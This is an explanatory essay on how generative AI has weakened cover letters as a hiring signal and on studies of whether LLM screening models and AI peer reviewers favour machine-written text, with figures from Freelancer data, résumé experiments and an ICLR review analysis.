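To measure tailoring, they had Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick grade proposals from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five concern the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the post, avoided boilerplate and understood the task. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific grades count double, but they drop to zero if the proposal is more than 96% identical to another by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's grades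 matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

The records also show that before ChatGPT, workers took an average of just under a minute and a half between opening the job post and applying. The effort being signaled was therefore very small, which makes its value to employers rather surprising. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, on jobs where the average winning bid was $113. Only the job-specific grades mattered to employers, who put no detectable value on general writing quality.

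The same worker scored higher on proposals that took longer, and hired workers who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A high score also predicted five-star work, but that link shrank by about 41% once Galdin and Silbert accounted for time spent. Employers seem to have used tailoring as a rough gauge of effort, and effort seems to have been a reasonable guide to results. This is close to what Spence's argument predicts.

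For jobs posted from late March 2024 on, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only $14.85. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. A worker's score no longer predicted five-star work, but the time she had spent still did.

Applicants' letters became more varied on Galdin and Silbert's measure, although Daniel Chait complained that employers can no longer tell applicants apart. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6, probably because some workers used models and others didn't. Employers could still see differences between letters, but those differences no longer helped them predict who would do good work.

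Galdin and Silbert say the signal collapsed, which is a little strong, since $14.85 is more than half of $25.67. Other things also changed on the platform between the two periods they compare, including a rise in the share of applications from newcomers. But the timing fits their explanation. The value of tailoring began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release and fell further once the platform introduced its own tool in April 2023.

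### A simulated market without letters

Nobody measured how able the hired workers were, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and used it to simulate what would happen if letters carried no information.

In the model, a worker chooses a bid b and an amount of effort e to maximise

P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2·exp(a))

Here P is her chance of being hired, c is her cost of doing the job, and a is her ability. The last term is the cost of effort. The model assumes, without testing, Spence's fourth premise that this cost falls as ability rises.

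Galdin and Silbert first estimated P from actual hiring decisions. Assuming that each worker made the best choice available to her, they then inferred c from her bid and a from her effort. If two workers faced the same chances and one spent much longer on her proposal, Galdin and Silbert inferred that effort was easier for her and counted her as more able. Finally, they estimated from employers' choices that employers would pay about $52 for a one standard deviation increase in ability. A worker's reputation, country and time of arrival explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so without letters an employer would have had little information about it.

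The simulation then removed the letters. Workers competed on price, and employers saw only bids and those background characteristics.

| Simulated outcome | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hires from the top fifth by ability | −19% |
| Hires from the bottom fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% ($108 to $103) |
| Share of jobs that lead to a hire | 40.9% to 40.2% |
| Workers' total surplus | −4% |
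| Employers' total surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Combined surplus | −1% |

The 19% and 14% figures come from comparing two simulated markets, not from observing real hiring. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs (they may, for instance, have better-paid work elsewhere), so they do badly when employers choose on price. The steepest fall, 24%, is among workers who are both able and high-cost.

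The real effect may have differed from the simulated one because the simulation makes letters worthless, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out the large increase in applications. "Ability" in the model also means little more than finding effort easy. Galdin and Silbert corrected for workers who read and type faster, but a worker with plenty of spare time could still look more able than she is. The link between effort and five-star ratings gives some reason to call this trait ability. Overall, the direction of the result is more certain than the exact percentages.

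### How employers adjusted

Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye studied the same platform's writing tool more directly in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, which they revised in November 2026. Freelancer launched the tool without warning on 19 April 2023, for everyone on its Plus membership or above at once. The researchers could therefore compare workers who gained access with workers on cheaper plans, before and after the launch. They measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert did, by the overlap in distinctive words between the letter and the job post.

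Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most. This is roughly what happens in Spence's example when a model makes the signal equally easy for everyone to produce. Workers with access also received about 5% more callbacks (private chats with the employer), but that result did not hold up when the comparison's assumptions were checked.

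The association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch, and the association with job offers disappeared. These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, with no unaffected group of employers for comparison, because all employers received a mixture of assisted and unassisted letters and couldn't tell them apart. GPT-4 had also come out a month earlier, so the platform's tool may not have caused all of the drop. But the drop came within a month of the launch and persisted. It was also larger among employers who had hired on the platform before (51%) than among those who hadn't (29%), which is what we would expect if employers who knew the old letters noticed the change sooner.

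Workers who wrote their own letters also lost out. The association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for letters written without the tool and by 70% for letters written with it, though some of the "unassisted" letters probably came from ChatGPT. An applicant who still puts in the work can no longer prove it, because her letter resembles one that took a single click.

Employers turned to work histories instead, giving a worker's reputation score 22% more weight in callbacks. That helps people with a record on the platform and makes it harder for newcomers to build one. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, 84% of the workers who applied had never won a job there.

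Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages. Their data end in September 2023, less than five months after the tool's launch, and they point out that Freelancer's reviews are an unusually good substitute for letters. A graduate applying for a first job has nothing comparable. Even before the tool, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks after controlling for other characteristics. Callbacks are rare and hard to predict, so a small number is normal, but letters were clearly a minor part of hiring on this platform.

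Neither study depends on employers using AI. The platform ranked applications mainly by reputation and ignored the proposal text. The signal therefore weakens as soon as applicants have models, even if employers don't use them and a person reads every letter that an employer opens.

Some effort may have moved from writing to editing. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of generating them. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than she usually did editing a letter, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. That is a large difference, but editing may not be the cause, because workers may edit more carefully when a job suits them.

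### Can help with writing make ability easier to see?

Bad writing can also hide ability. A competent programmer who writes clumsy English may lose a job to a less able one who writes well. Correcting her English then gives the employer better information. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, call this the "clarity view" and contrast it with the "signaling view", in which good writing is itself a sign of ability.

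They tested the two views on 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. A random half received software that underlined errors and suggested corrections as they wrote their profiles, which serve as résumés on the platform. The software was not generative, so it couldn't write a profile for them. In their first month, jobseekers with the software were 8% more likely to be hired, and those hired earned 10% more per hour. Employers' private ratings of these workers were no lower, and employers were just as likely to hire the same worker again. If errors had been a useful warning of poor work, employers who no longer saw them should have been disappointed.

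This is good evidence that correcting errors does little harm, but it doesn't contradict the findings from Freelancer. The software worked on a general profile, and jobseekers still had to write a cover letter for each job themselves, so it didn't replace the job-specific effort that employers on Freelancer had paid for. In the journal version, published in 2025, Wiles and colleagues make a more modest claim than in the working paper. They call writing "an imperfect signal of ability" and say that clearer writing can also help employers judge ability.

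*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) explains that generative AI should help an evaluator when it improves experts' pitches more than non-experts', and hurt when it does the reverse. Suppose experts' pitches would score 7 out of 10 without AI and non-experts' pitches 5. If AI adds 1 point for experts and 2.5 for non-experts, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, and ordinary variation between pitches will hide it. If AI adds 2 points for experts and 0.5 for non-experts, the gap grows to 3.5 and experts are easier to pick out.

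In experiments in 2023, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Each person wrote about both a field they knew and one they didn't. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in those fields judged whether each writer was an expert. ChatGPT increased their errors by 4–9% on average and made them more willing to pay for a background check or market research. For writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT made the judgments more accurate. Experts in that group gained more from it than non-experts, perhaps because they already knew the English terms of their field and could steer the model.

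That exception may not last, because it depends on the model needing an expert's guidance, and models have improved a lot since 2023. The evaluators also knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, while employers usually have to guess.

A field experiment in the Netherlands suggests that some parts of a cover letter were harder for ChatGPT to improve than others. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students write cover letters in spring 2024 for entry-level jobs at one of four large companies. Some students could use ChatGPT, after ten minutes of training in writing prompts, and the others could not. The companies' own recruiters graded the letters without knowing about the two groups. Letters from the ChatGPT group were better by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest gains among weaker applicants, but the recruiters were no more likely to want to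 interview the students who wrote them. The recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation, but ChatGPT mainly improved standard passages such as the introduction and conclusion. It removed 39% of grammatical errors but used longer words, and the recruiters found the letters no clearer overall.

The students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, without much success. This may be because the model has no information about why an applicant wants a job unless the applicant provides it. But the sample was only 137 students, and they used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which letters were written with ChatGPT's help. When they were told, they rated the best unassisted letters more highly. So recruiters still valued effort when they could be sure of it, but couldn't recognise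 it from the text.

### How much of the effort was waste?

Even a signal that works can be a waste of effort. In Spence's basic model, education doesn't make anyone more productive, and workers get it only to stand out. The letter in the earlier example serves the same purpose. Suppose that half of the workers are able, and that employers who can't tell them apart pay everyone 20, halfway between 0 and 40. When letters took a lot of effort, able workers ended up with 40 − 20 = 20 and the others with nothing, an average of 10. When an AI model writes the letters, everyone ends up with 20 − 1 = 19.

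Able workers have lost 1, the others have gained 19, and employers pay the same in total. The average gain of 9 equals the average effort that workers no longer spend on letters. On these assumptions, the signal only moved money from one group to another and used up effort in doing so, and society is better off without it.

The result changes if it matters who does which job. An employer with a difficult task may lose a lot by hiring the wrong person, so a letter that prevents this mistake is worth some effort. Galdin and Silbert's simulation includes both considerations, and combined surplus falls by only 1%. Employers hire less able workers but also pay them less, and workers save the effort of writing. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate an efficiency loss of up to 0.8%, using a model calibrated to their own experiments.

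The simulated market loses only 1% overall, but hiring shifts away from its most able workers, who lose almost a fifth of their hires. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much one cares that hiring rewards ability. The 1% figure is also for small coding jobs that pay around $100 each, where a bad hire doesn't last long. A bad permanent hire or medical school admission could do far more harm relative to the effort of applying.

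AI may not have saved applicants effort overall. Before ChatGPT, the average job on Freelancer drew 29 applications that took 1.47 minutes each, or about 43 minutes in total. In the later data, it drew 63 applications that took 1.08 minutes each, or about 68 minutes. This comparison is rough because the platform could time only some of the applications. Still, applicants together seem to have spent longer competing for each job, with letters that were less informative to employers.

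Galdin and Silbert suggest that the outcome depends on what applicants are trying to do. Applicants competing fiercely for any job will use a model to look as strong as possible. If work is easier to find, they might use it to explain which kinds of job they want, and better writing would then help both them and employers.

### When employers send the cheap message

The time it takes to write a job advertisement gives applicants a reason to think that the employer means to hire someone. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton report a large field experiment on an online labour market, in which they offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job advertisement. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches did not increase.

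The additional posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring. The assisted posts were also more generic and told applicants less about the work. Jobseekers couldn't tell the serious employers from the casual ones, so they wasted time applying to the casual ones. Employers have the same problem with cover letters. This experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after comparisons from Freelancer, because the drafts were given to employers at random.

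Casual job posts were already common. Greenhouse's internal data, as reported by Axios, suggest that 18–22% of posted jobs in a typical quarter are "ghost jobs" that the company isn't actively trying to fill. An applicant who suspects that one advertisement in five is a ghost has good reason to send more applications and put less work into each. Employers who receive more applications with less work in them have less reason to read them closely. Posts and letters that take little effort to write could therefore make each other worse, which would be an interaction effect. To measure it, a platform would have to give writing tools to random groups of both employers and applicants in the same market. These experiments each changed only one side.

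## Do screening models favour machine-written applications?

If an employer uses a model for the first reading, and the model scores machine-written letters higher than a person would, applicants who write their own letters lose out twice, because their effort no longer stands out and the software marks them down. Researchers have tested for this bias with product descriptions, résumés, cover letters and commercial screening software. Most found some favouritism, though the kind varied between studies.

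### Four kinds of favouritism

An evaluator model could favour machine-written text in at least four ways:

1. It prefers AI text to human text, whichever model wrote it.
2. It prefers its own text to another model's.
3. It prefers text with a label that names it as the author.
4. It prefers features, such as wording close to the job advertisement, that some writers use more than others.

What applicants can do depends on why a screening model would favour AI text. If models prefer AI text in general, any chatbot will help. If each model prefers its own text, an applicant has to guess which model the employer uses. A preference based on authorship labels matters only if someone tells the model who wrote the letter. If models respond to particular features of the writing, a person could learn to use them without AI.

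One experiment could separate all four. People and several models would write letters for the same candidates, and people and the same models would score every letter. Here are invented average scores for two models.

| | Human reader | Model A reads | Model B reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human writer** | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Model A writes** | 6.2 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| **Model B writes** | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

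Human readers score the AI letters 0.2 points higher than the human-written ones, so the AI letters may be slightly better. But each model scores the other model's letters 1 point higher than the human-written ones, and the extra 0.8 points are a general preference for AI text. Each model scores its own letters another 0.5 points higher, which is a preference for its own text over another model's.

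To test labels, the researchers would tell the evaluator, at random, either that it had written the letter or that another model had. To test features, they would change one at a time, for example by making a human letter repeat more of the advertisement. Features might explain both the 0.8 and the 0.5 if models tend to reward the habits they share and each has a few of its own.

### Products, abstracts and films

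Early work focused on whether models favour their own text. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested models on news summaries and found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. This suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked instead whether models favour AI text over human text. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the human and AI versions. In the product test, they had to say which product a client should buy. An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), reports that GPT-4 reduced each human advertisement to a plain list of features to keep the facts equal, and that the writer model worked from that list without seeing the original.

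Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, counted the choices in the study's public data again. The five models each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77–95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. Because the study had both human and AI readers, this difference can be measured as an interaction effect of 41–59 percentage points. People mostly preferred the human-written descriptions, so it's hard to argue that the models were simply choosing better advertisements.

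Laurito and colleagues called the evidence of bias inconclusive for paper abstracts, since GPT-4 may simply write better ones. In the 2024 version, people chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, and most of the models chose them 70–82% of the time. The researchers described their human comparison as preliminary because the readers were a small group of research assistants rather than real customers.

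Żatuchin used the same data to test whether models prefer their own text to other models', comparing the same cells as in the invented table: those where a model judges its own text and those where it judges another model's. Models chose their own text over the human version 1.9 percentage points more often than they chose another model's text over it, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check the calculation. At least these five older models shared a large preference for AI text, and any additional preference for their own was small.

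### Human and AI résumé summaries

In the February 2026 version of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang report a similar test on job applications. For each of their 2,245 human-written résumés, several models wrote a new executive summary from the rest of the résumé. The researchers asked for summaries of typical human length so that evaluators would not reward length. The evaluator model then received two summaries of the same person in random order, without the rest of the résumé or a job description, and chose the stronger one.

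The study measures self-preference as the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one. A model that picks its own 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time has a self-preference of 82 percentage points. Pagan and colleagues cite this difference as the share of choices, which understates the effect. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human ones, by between 26 and 98 percentage points.

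These raw figures could reflect better writing, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. One was a regression that accounted for measurable properties of each summary, including its length, its tone, its use of pronouns and verbs, and its similarity to the rest of the résumé. The remaining advantage of the evaluator's own text is a coefficient β, which converts back into a difference between selection rates:

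self-preference = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

A β of 2.3 gives roughly 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. With these controls, the five larger models still had self-preferences of 67–82%, with GPT-4o the highest, while two small models had 28% and 12%. The original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), gave a range of 68–88%, so readers may see either range.

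The other control was human judgment. Eighteen people each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries even when people had judged the human version better.

Neither control is complete, because counts of pronouns and long words don't show whether a summary is convincing, and only three people judged each type of comparison. Still, the human judgments make it unlikely that quality explains the whole gap. The preference persisted when the models revised the human summary instead of writing a new one, although it was generally weaker.

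### The simulated shortlist

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, they entered each of five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the evaluator. The evaluator then chose four of the ten résumés. They report that résumés with the evaluator's summary were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

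These percentages can be read in two ways. If 60% is a relative increase, about 2.5 of the four places went to AI versions instead of an even 2. But elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a difference in percentage points, which would mean 3.5 of the four. The simulation also doesn't control separately for writing quality, so one version may describe the candidate better than the other, even though both describe the same person.

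The University of Maryland, where Xu is a doctoral candidate, describes this in *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) as an advantage for candidates who use the same AI system as the employer. The simulation doesn't show that using the same system matters, because it compared summaries written by the evaluating model only with human-written ones. A summary from a different model might have done just as well.

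Xu and colleagues compared models with one another in a separate test. Positive numbers in this table mean that the evaluator favoured its own summaries, and negative numbers mean that it favoured the other model's.

| Evaluator | Against GPT-4o | Against DeepSeek-V3 | Against LLaMA 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | −39% | +45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +28% | – | +69% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +2% | −7% | – |

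All three models favoured DeepSeek's summaries when they had the choice. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over GPT-4o's by a larger margin (39%) than DeepSeek did (28%), the opposite of what self-preference would predict for that pair. LLaMA was close to indifferent throughout.

These figures are not adjusted for quality, and the two methods of adjusting for it give different results. In the regression, only DeepSeek consistently favoured its own text, by 12–16%. When human judgments were used to control for quality, DeepSeek showed no significant self-preference, while LLaMA favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 13%. The evidence that models favour their own text over other models' is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they favour AI text over human text. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and employers now have much newer ones.

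### Instructions and voting as fixes

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the evaluator's preference for its own summaries over human ones. In the first, they told the evaluator to focus on the text's quality and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. In the second, they took a majority vote among the evaluator and two very small LLaMA models that showed little self-preference.

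| Self-preference over human text | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it worked well only for LLaMA 3.3. Voting reduced the preference by at least 60% for all three models. That figure may overstate the improvement, because a small model can appear unbiased simply because it judges applications poorly.

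Suppose that both small models choose at random, while GPT-4o picks its own summary 91% of the time. The small models agree on GPT-4o's summary a quarter of the time, and half of the time they split and GPT-4o decides. Its summary then wins 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 70.5% of the votes, and its measured self-preference falls from 82% to 41%. Adding two random voters would therefore halve the bias without making the decisions any better. The test measured only bias, so recommending voting would also require evidence that the panel chose the better summaries more often.

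A panel of capable models would add less noise, but it might not remove the bias. All five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, so a vote among them would have given the same result.

### When every applicant uses AI

If every applicant uses AI, a general preference for AI text helps nobody in particular, and the choice of model becomes more important. Pagan and colleagues studied this situation with their eleven writer models and nine evaluator models. The 414,000 scores allowed them to compare letters by different models for the same candidate. Their preference gap measures how far an evaluator e scores letters by writer w above or below its own average for the same candidates:

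gap(e, w) = average over all jobs j and candidates c of [ s(e, j, c, w) − s̄(e, j, c) ]

Here s is the evaluator's score for one letter and s̄ is the evaluator's average score across all eleven letters for the same candidate. If a candidate's letters average 6.0 and Gemini's letter scores 6.4, Gemini's gap for that candidate is +0.4.

When evaluators saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest average gap, at +0.45 on the ten-point scale. GPT-4o-mini followed at +0.44, while its successor, GPT-5-mini, was at −0.12. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, came last at −0.53. The evaluators largely agreed on this ranking.

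Adding the CV reduced the largest gap to +0.12 and changed the order of the gaps, with GPT-4o-mini dropping from near the top to slightly below average. For comparison, close and moderate fits differed by 2.25 points when scored on the CV alone. Studies that show evaluators only a letter or a summary, as Xu and colleagues' did, may therefore overstate how much the writing affects the score of a full application.

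Pagan and colleagues say that self-preference becomes more prominent once the CV is included. When models scored their own letters, the gaps were +0.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, +0.19 for GPT-5-mini and +0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the evaluators generally favoured these three models' letters, so subtracting each model's average gap leaves only about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points that could come from a model judging its own text. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not favour its own letters.

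### How many candidates lose their place

A tenth of a point matters only if it changes which candidates get through. To test whether it does, Pagan and colleagues had each evaluator rank the 50 candidates for a job by CV alone. They then gave each of the top 25 candidates a letter written by one model and each of the bottom 25 a letter written by another, and counted how many candidates fell out of the top 25.

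Some candidates changed places even when everyone used the same writer model, because scores varied and many candidates had similar ones. On average, this displaced 8.2% of the top group, or about two people in 25. The worst pairing, in which the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, displaced a further 7.3%, or 1.8 people. For the most sensitive evaluators, this additional displacement reached about 3.2 people.

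The worst pairing is unlikely because it requires every strong candidate to use the least favoured model. Pagan and colleagues chose the two laptop models to represent applicants who can't pay for AI, but many people without a subscription use the free version of a commercial chatbot. Both laptop models are also small, so their low scores may reflect weaker writing rather than bias against free tools. The displacement is likely to be smaller than 1.8 in 25 among applicants who use popular chatbots.

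How neutral an evaluator is between writers depends on which documents it sees. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the evaluator most sensitive to the choice of writer when it saw letters alone, and the least sensitive when it also saw the CV. DeepSeek V3.2 became more sensitive when it also saw the CV. An employer that wants a neutral evaluator would therefore have to test it on the same combination of documents that applicants send.

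### What the evaluators reward

To explain the preferences, Pagan and colleagues also measured properties of each letter, such as its length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement, and used a regression to estimate how each was related to the scores. In the letter-only test, similarity to the advertisement had the largest average weight, 0.83, followed by readability at 0.30. All nine evaluators rewarded both and penalised letters with many paragraphs.

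Readability and similarity to the job advertisement help to explain how the writer models ranked. GPT-4o-mini's letters were closest to the advertisements, and evaluators scored them highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the least readable letters and scored lower. When evaluators could see the CV, a letter's similarity to it mattered as much as similarity to the advertisement.

The measured features explained almost exactly as much variation in the scores as the identity of the writer model did (0.910 against 0.911). Pagan and colleagues conclude that little of the effect comes from a hidden "fingerprint" that evaluators recognise. This is plausible, but the features may be correlated with something the study did not measure, such as how convincing the argument is. To show that similarity to the advertisement causes higher scores, the researchers would need to vary that similarity while keeping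 the rest of the letter the same.

The study's results are also the most open to the objection that evaluators prefer better letters. It shows that scores depend on the writer model even when the candidate is the same, but it doesn't rule out that the favoured letters are better. A close match to the advertisement might show that a letter addresses the job, and before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer paid for that kind of tailoring. Because the study had no human readers, it can't show whether the evaluators reward useful tailoring or just repeated keywords.

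### A test of two commercial products

Employers often buy screening software rather than write their own prompts. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two such products, Manatal and Talenteria, and published the results in July as *Humanless Resources?*. Two staff members applied for invented vacancies at their own organisation, one as a legal officer and one as a technologist. Each wrote one CV, had ChatGPT write another, and submitted both repeatedly to identical listings.

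Both products favoured the ChatGPT versions. On Talenteria, the technologist's own CV scored between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10, while the ChatGPT version scored 4.4 or 4.57. On Manatal, the human-written CV usually got a 28% match, and the ChatGPT version got up to 78%.

The ChatGPT CVs were not better by ordinary standards. They left out the names of employers and universities, and one listed education as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". This would probably have put off a recruiter, which makes it the clearest case here of software rewarding an application that a person would not.

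But the test doesn't show that the products favoured text because AI wrote it. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the staff members' own CVs were "bare-bones" lists of education and work experience, while ChatGPT received the full job listing. Talenteria (2026) replied that a CV tailored to an advertisement's wording may score higher because it contains more matching terms. That fits Pagan and colleagues' finding about similarity to the advertisement. A third CV, written by a person using phrases copied from the listing, would have helped separate the two explanations.

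The scores were also inconsistent. Talenteria scored the same human-written CV for the legal job anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23, so it could pass or fail if the pass mark were 6. The test had only two candidates, so it can't show how common the advantage is. Talenteria says it was using GPT-4-generation models at the time and has since replaced them, while Manatal did not respond.

### Is a model biased if its text is better?

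A model can correctly prefer its own text when that text is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between the score a model gives its own answer and a "gold" judgment of that answer's quality. Żatuchin reports that in this study, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, so some of it seems to come from style.

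Another problem is that a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer by guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) takes cases where the evaluator's answer was worse than the alternative and replaces it with an equally inferior answer from another model. If the evaluator chooses the replacement as often as it chose its own answer, it wasn't favouring itself.

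On one set of general instructions, the model Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time and for other models' inferior answers about 32.7% of the time, so only 4.9 points could be self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control, the rate for other models' answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery's test on news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than it voted for other models' inferior summaries. Some larger models still favoured themselves on certain tasks.

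This strongly challenges the idea that models favour their own text over other models' text, but is much weaker evidence against a general preference for AI text over human text, because a model that prefers all AI text equally would also choose the replacement. The human choices in Laurito and colleagues' product test remain the best evidence on whether models have that general preference.

Models may share a preference for AI text because it is familiar to them. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that evaluator models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. AI text might be more predictable to most models than human text, and a model's own text might be slightly more predictable still. Evaluators could then favour AI writing without recognising it as AI writing.

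Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style altogether. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and then scored all the selections without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other model also ranked them among the best. After accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the evaluators, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in the average scores. (This excludes two evaluators that put at least 81% of their ratings on just two adjacent scores.)

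Labels had a clear effect, however. Chae and colleagues told the evaluators that a selection was either their own or another language model's, regardless of who had made it. The average score was about 0.4 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten models. Screening models seldom receive such labels, but if applicants had to disclose which AI they used, the disclosure itself might change their scores.

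Some recent work still finds self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked their own medical answers with how other models ranked the same answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than other models did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding names would not have solved the problem. This is stronger evidence than a simple win rate because it compares rankings of the same answer, but agreement about medical facts may also contribute to the effect. A model that rates a treatment as effective will probably recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly.

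Models may also favour text from other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never let a model score its own output, and Żatuchin reports that it still found an advantage of 3.4–8.4 points for text from the same family. However, Żatuchin also cites a study by Yang and colleagues that tested 20 evaluators on pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight models favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text. Only some models, on some tasks, therefore seem to prefer their own text to that of other models, so an applicant who tries to match the employer's model could easily gain nothing.

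### What remains unknown about live hiring

In *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, employers describe using automated tools to score and rank CVs and written applications before any direct human contact. But none of the studies discussed here followed real applicants for real vacancies. Xu and colleagues used real résumés but no real employer, Pagan and colleagues matched CVs with jobs their owners had never applied for, and Privacy International tested real products with invented vacancies. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a newer audit with 16,800 evaluations, relies on résumés that GPT-5.6 generated.

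These studies don't show whether AI evaluators cause people who write their own applications to get fewer interviews. A recruiter who reads the shortlisted files might correct some of the evaluator's errors, but won't see the good candidates it rejected. An employer might also give the AI score so little weight that small differences rarely matter. The studies also don't show whether the favoured applicants do worse at the job, which would be the most direct evidence that the evaluator chose badly.

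An employer could answer part of this question with its own records. It could take human-written applications, have several models rewrite them without adding facts, and have both recruiters and its screening software score every version. It could then interview some candidates regardless of their scores and compare how those it hires perform. Without those interviews, the employer would learn only about people the software had let through.

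## Peer review: are AI reviewers kind to AI-written papers?

Employers keep their applications and scores private, but some scientific conferences publish theirs. In machine learning, researchers publish mainly at conferences. Authors submit a full paper without their names on it, and three or four other researchers each write a review and give a score, often from 1 to 10. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their scores, and a senior researcher called an area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. One large conference, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), keeps all papers, including rejected ones, online with their reviews and scores. Human and AI-assisted papers each receive both human and AI-assisted reviews, so researchers can fill in the whole two-by-two table with real decisions.

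### AI use at ICLR 2026

In November 2025 Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, checked the papers and reviews for ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the software classed 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Authors seemed to rely on AI less than reviewers did. About 61% of papers were mostly human-written, and 9% were more than half AI text. According to TechStory, 199 papers (about 1%) were entirely AI-generated. ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use models if they disclosed it.

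If AI use in papers and reviews were independent, about 2% of the reviews, or 1,400, would be fully AI-generated reviews of papers that were at least half AI text.

The 21% figure depends on the detector. Pangram's software classed no human reviews from 2022 as fully generated, but that test doesn't show how well it distinguishes a generated review from one a person wrote and a model polished. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's software with another detector on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's software classed 24% of the reviews as fully generated and 32% as refined by AI, while the other detector classed 5% as generated and 61% as refined. So it is fairly safe to say that most reviews involved AI, but much less clear how many had no human author.

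AI use in papers may also have grown since then. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, found that 273 of 969 submissions (28%) to its 2026 position paper track had AI text in every passage that Pangram's software checked. Position papers argue for a view rather than report new experiments, so the share among ordinary research papers could be quite different.

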